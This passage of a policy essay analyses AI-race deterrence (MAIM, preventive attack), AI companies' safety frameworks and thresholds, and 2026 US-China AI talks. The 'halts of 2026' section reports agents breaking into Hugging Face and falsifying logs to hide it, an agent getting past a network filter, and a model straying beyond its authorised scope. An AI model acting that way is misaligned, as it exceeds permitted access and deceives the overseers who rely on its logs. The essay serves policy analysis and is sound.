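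If an attack would certainly prevent domination, the government should attack after such an alarm only if domination would be at least 3.7 times as bad as the attack and its consequences. A government that considers domination 100 times as bad should attack even when the chance of it is 1 per cent. So the more seriously a government takes MAIM's premises, the weaker the evidence it will need to attack, and a developer that has stopped well short of a recursion may still be attacked. Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming had the same result.

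More spying would reduce these errors but create other dangers. AI Frontiers points out that a spy who can observe a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival may not believe the spying is only for reassurance. Each side may also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If each expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to attack first.

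Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could bomb a data centre without following any doctrine. But a doctrine may affect how afraid governments are and which responses they prepare. In an earlier critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

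### Can a vague threat deter?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction relied on nuclear attacks being hard to mistake for anything else, and on the near certainty that the victim could retaliate. AI development has no comparably clear event, so the United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. China's threat of sabotage may also not be believable, because an attack might set off a war. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

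Rehman and colleagues also saw no obvious threshold at which to attack, and they doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since added that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest. That would give states less reason to attack, as well as no clear moment to do it. But the lack of a clear threshold becomes more dangerous if he is wrong about the pace, or if leaders think he is.

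Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons after a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how severe, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "no AGI" would be too vague a line to guide anyone, but they expect governments to clarify a vague line through talks. If talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show its rival that the rival's project has gone too far.

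The comparison with the power grid is not very convincing. Foreign governments may have little reason to black out American cities in peacetime, and anyone who did so would know it was an attack. AI companies, by contrast, train new models routinely. They would have to work out from a vague threat which of these models were dangerous, and they lose money by being cautious.

The argument for graded sabotage is better, because if China's first response were a limited cyberattack, the United States could learn roughly where the threshold was without suffering a catastrophe. But an American government that expected a mild first response might continue until that response came, as Upland did when it expected only a port closure. That plan works only if the rival reacts quickly and the builder can undo its last step, and AI development may not meet either condition.

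Covert sabotage has another weakness as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces and note that training results are hard to predict anyway, which gives an attacker cover. But engineers who blame a failed training run on a software fault won't learn that their country crossed a rival's line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, because a developer will still fear losing its investment. That fear may discourage large projects in general, but the developer still wouldn't know which project to stop.

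### A one-in-four estimate

One of these critics has put numbers on the theory. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker, then breaks MAIM into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
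3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney has doubts about the first step, partly because many influential people in China are sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and because disabling a nuclear arsenal would be difficult even with AI. At the second step, China may fear escalation or expect to catch up. At the third, hawks in Washington may see backing down as weakness, though most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world.

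On the same figures, the chance that China attacks successfully enough to cause a six-month delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent covers only the cases in which the United States then backs down. The other 17 percentage points are cases in which it refuses, and some of those could end in war. Delaney thinks each more violent option is much less likely than the one before, so most of the attacks would probably be cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

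Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to hit back hard. Delaney also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the decisions. The second step counts only actual attacks, so if a threat alone made the United States hold back, that step would count as a failure even though deterrence had worked.

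Small changes in the figures also change the answer considerably. The product falls to 15 per cent if each figure is 10 points lower and rises to 39 per cent if each is 10 points higher. The figures are one analyst's judgement, so it is safer to conclude that sabotage is a serious possibility than to rely on any of these numbers.

### Who would attack whom?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find a low probability of war over AGI. This need not contradict Delaney, who also counts attacks that fall far short of war. A later version of their study, published by RAND, identifies four things that affect the risk:

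- what kind of shift in power a state expects, including how large and sudden it would be;
- how well an attack, or some other preventive measure, would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable.

The first three broadly match the terms in Powell's condition for preventive war. But leaders act on their beliefs about each, and no government has experience of AGI. According to passages from the study quoted in Import AI, an AI research newsletter, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also think the change will be rapid and the first to adopt AGI will stay ahead.

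American exercises show a similar pattern on a small scale. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Import AI concludes that warning governments about how powerful AI may become might help them prepare better, but might also make them more willing to attack. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently behaves as if a decisive moment were close.

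More surprisingly, Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this result. MAIM mostly describes a laggard attacking the leader, but if this finding is right, the dangerous moment may come after one country has AGI and a second is about to get it.

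In the nuclear precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the proposed target was a country trying to join the nuclear powers. While the United States was the only nuclear power, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack in either case. A country that is behind in AI therefore also has to worry about its rival's reaction threshold, even if it never takes the lead.

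### Four ways to avoid an attack

If a rival fears the gap between the two countries rather than the level either has reached, the leader could aim to *keep capabilities balanced*. Its precautionary limit would then be a maximum lead. Delaney describes a version in which the United States and China slowly advance together, each still able to sabotage the other. But a lead that seems tolerable today may not remain so. Suppose China is six months behind, and American AI systems start to do research ten times as fast. A six-month lead would then represent five years of research at the old pace. To keep the balance, the leader would have to slow down or share its methods before its AI systems began to accelerate AI research.

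In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr also puts resilience first, and would disperse, conceal and protect AI facilities.

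Fortifying data centres contradicts MAIM, which depends on their staying vulnerable. It might also provoke an attack before the work was finished, just as Lowland had reason to bomb the dam before Upland completed its air defences. Other kinds of resilience seem less likely to provoke an attack. If China is confident that its nuclear forces can survive anything American AI might produce, it has less reason to fear an American lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, James Fearon argues that those forces probably can survive. No state could fully rehearse a disarming strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. The United States might therefore gain by not undermining China's ability to retaliate.

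Under a policy of *mutual restraint*, the two governments would promise not to attack AI programmes, as Mazarr proposes, and the leading state would demonstrate that it was not using AI to subjugate others. They could begin with a danger they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Promises about future power would still be hard to make believable, for the reasons Patell and Guest describe. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one wants MAIM, because any agreement to slow down would need verification.

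In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for moving faster. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot judge each other's progress. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when there were crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period, and that AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions. She assumes that governments can observe some of each other's progress, for example through published test results, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

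Her argument works if the danger builds up with time. Suppose each ambiguous year carries a 3 per cent risk of a mistaken attack. The combined risk is 26 per cent over ten years but only 14 per cent over five. But if doubling the speed of development also doubles the annual risk, the combined risk over five years is 27 per cent, so going faster does not reduce it. Powell's model suggests that a faster shift in power may be even more dangerous, because the declining side gives up fewer good years by attacking at once.

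Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects in the same collection that companies competing on speed already neglect safety. He expects AI that can do most economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, decades before Kreps expects full AGI. Speed could also destroy the openness her argument requires, since a developer racing for a decisive lead has good reason to hide how close it is. Her argument therefore supports publishing test results and the amount of computing power in use more strongly than it supports speed. Governments could publish both without bringing AGI any closer.

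## Where have AI developers and governments stopped short?

AI companies began writing down their own stopping points in 2023, before any law required it. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

### How a company's safety framework works

A company first names a *capability threshold*, an ability that would be dangerous without better protection, such as giving substantial help to someone making biological weapons. It then runs tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches that threshold. The distance between the warning and the threshold is the safety margin. If a model sets off the warning, the company must either strengthen its safeguards or stop. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

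Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computation had grown fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer" between warning signs and dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective computation. With a sixfold margin, the tests give a warning from 100 units onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 units and finds nothing, but the next test comes at four times that level, 396, which is still short of 600. With only a threefold margin, the warnings would start at 200, so Anthropic could test at 199, find nothing, and not test again until 796, when the model was already dangerous. The margin therefore has to be larger than the gap between tests. Even the sixfold margin might leave little time, because if effective computation grew tenfold a year, the model would get from 396 to 600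 units in about nine weeks.

Anthropic based the sixfold figure on its testing schedule rather than on its uncertainty about where the danger began. A fisheries margin, by contrast, reflects uncertainty about where overfishing begins. Nobody knew how to design a test that would trigger at one-sixth of an unknown threshold. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and asked staff to forecast whether a model might reach a threshold before the next round.

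In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting to find out. This is a precautionary limit in the sense used for Upland's dam, except that Anthropic still released the model.

Most thresholds in these policies are checkpoints that a company may pass if it has the required safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. At High, it must have safeguards before it releases a model, and at Critical, it must also have them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this on 1 September and began to release the model two days later, but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group.

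### What happens if a competitor goes ahead?

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training if its models were becoming too capable for its safeguards. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

The exception has widened since then. From October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

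Other companies have similar clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

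The argument about incremental risk holds only for some dangers. If a competitor releases a model that will give terrorists a usable recipe for a weapon, a second model with the same recipe adds little risk, because anyone who wants the recipe already has it. But if two unsafe models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so the company that follows adds nearly as much danger as the first.

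Anthropic's newer condition has a different weakness. The leading AI systems are so close in capability that a company may seldom have a lead it considers significant. The condition would then not require Anthropic to stop when the race was closest, which is also when models of an AI race predict the most corner-cutting. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company achieves little while the others continue. Like the suicide-region model, this argument assumes that the others will not respond to the pause.

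### The halts of 2026

Anthropic halted some of its work later that year despite having dropped the pledge, and OpenAI halted more. The first halts followed an accident in July, when agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

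| When | What stopped | What came before it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic's riskier training environments and its external cyber evaluations | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests | Several weeks for the environments |
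| Late September | OpenAI's other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date given |

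In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks in a training environment, which is the set of tasks and tools it practises with. OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent's bypassing of internet restrictions triggered the September pause, though the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic then delayed pre-training in November.

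In every case in the table, the company halted because of something its own models had done, so it was responding to a hazard. The halts look more like reactions to a near miss than like stopping short, because most came after a model had already entered a system without permission. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of test results, before the public had the model. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was another exception.

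The halts also delayed companies much less than a real precautionary limit might. Two weeks is about a tenth of the four or five months that separated the leading models in late 2025. A company willing to lose a tenth of that gap might not be willing to lose all of it.

Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in response. Anthropic paused in the same month as OpenAI, but because of its own models' behaviour. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broadest pause. These launches are weak evidence because a model launched in September was mostly trained earlier. We cannot tell whether the others slowed without knowing what they were training that month, which they do not publish. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied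 that the industry had no need to slow down.

### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed replacing these separate halts with a common one. The first step is for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, with common limits and cooperation between governments to follow. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

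The later steps depend on a lead over rivals. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Amodei wants the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", which he says would give them the breathing room to pace effectively. A country a year ahead can use some of that year for safety work without being overtaken. But as we saw with preventive attacks, a large lead is also what a rival has most reason to fear. A larger lead could therefore give Washington more room below the hazard threshold while leaving it less room below Beijing's reaction threshold.

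The American government rejected the idea within days. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

China's foreign ministry also objected, replying to Amodei that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow down as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

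Each government thus suspects that a slowdown would help the other, and each has a point about a different kind of slowdown. Trump has said that the United States leads by at least a year. If only American companies stopped for six months, that lead would shrink to about six months, and China would gain. If both countries stopped for six months, the United States would still be a year ahead when they resumed, and China would have had no chance to catch up in the meantime. An agreement that slowed the United States more than China might answer Beijing's objection, but it would strengthen Washington's. Amodei's plan would not offer Beijing such an agreement, since he wants the American lead to stay large.

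Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggests starting with shared practices in cybersecurity and measures against terrorists who might use AI. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. This needs no treaty or inspectors, a considerable advantage because AI is hard to verify, but it doesn't protect either country from the other's mistakes.

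### From Beijing to Washington

The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since the spring. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House did not confirm it. In June, Xi publicly warned of a "loss of control" of the technology.

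At the first talks, on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. He kept US chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Trump played down the talks before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September. He said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

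This time the two governments' accounts agreed on the main points. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things under the name Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of these agreements limits what either country may build. As he left the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

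### What an incident channel could do

The channel matters because an AI accident can look like an attack. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If such an agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems and shut the hospital down, Beijing would have to judge whether Washington had ordered the breach.

Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, Washington would send a prompt warning 90 per cent of the time. If it was deliberate, Washington might still claim an accident, say 60 per cent of the time. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate only to 14 per cent, while silence raises it to 50 per cent. Having a channel that goes unused could therefore be worse than having none.

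Washington might also stay quiet because it did not know about an accident. If American companies concealed half of their accidents from the government, Washington would send a warning in only 45 per cent of real accidents. A warning would then make a deliberate attack look more likely, at 25 per cent, because a government that ordered an attack always knows about it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on how serious an incident must be for one country to alert the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would produce more warnings, but each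 warning might show the other side what a new model can do. Triolo thinks whether the warning channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The emergency mechanism was still not operational by mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials still mostly contacted each other directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

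### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China also reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit.

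The next day Trump went further at a press conference in Washington. He said "super intelligence" might be too super, so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", although two months earlier he had wanted to leave everything as it was. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and Bessent insisted that the United States "must stay ahead" (both quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

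Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, reads this as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)), which is close to what Bessent himself said. This aim is coherent if guardrails concern how people use AI, but it rules out limits that would reassure a rival about the size of the American lead.

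Trump may also struggle to keep his promises, since his party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to carry them out. In Patell and Guest's terms, this is a type-shift problem, because Beijing has to consider who will govern the United States after him.

### What has actually been limited?

The most specific result from Shenzhen was the agreement on human involvement in major military decisions, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not settled which operations count as major, what counts as human involvement, or how anyone would check. Altman would call such a line imprecise and unverifiable. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation meets the agreement's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA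 that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

Neither government has announced a limit on its own AI development. They have no joint cap on computing power, capability or the size of a lead. One proposal for reassurance, placing American AI chips with a foreign host, has become less likely because Trump said at his press conference that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

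The real limits are on what China can buy. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If the United States enforced its rules perfectly, China could lose almost two-fifths of the computing power it was expected to have. These restrictions are a way for the United States to stay ahead, and China could easily see them as a continuation of the race.

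China's response so far has been restrained. Its commerce ministry said the new rules violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options" (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

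Here each side holds back on condition that its rival does too, and the arrangement may last because each can quickly see whether shipments have stopped. Nobody can yet check a rival's AI capabilities this way. China has also not said how strictly the United States could enforce the chip rules before it would retaliate, so American officials who tighten enforcement won't know how close they are to another reaction threshold.
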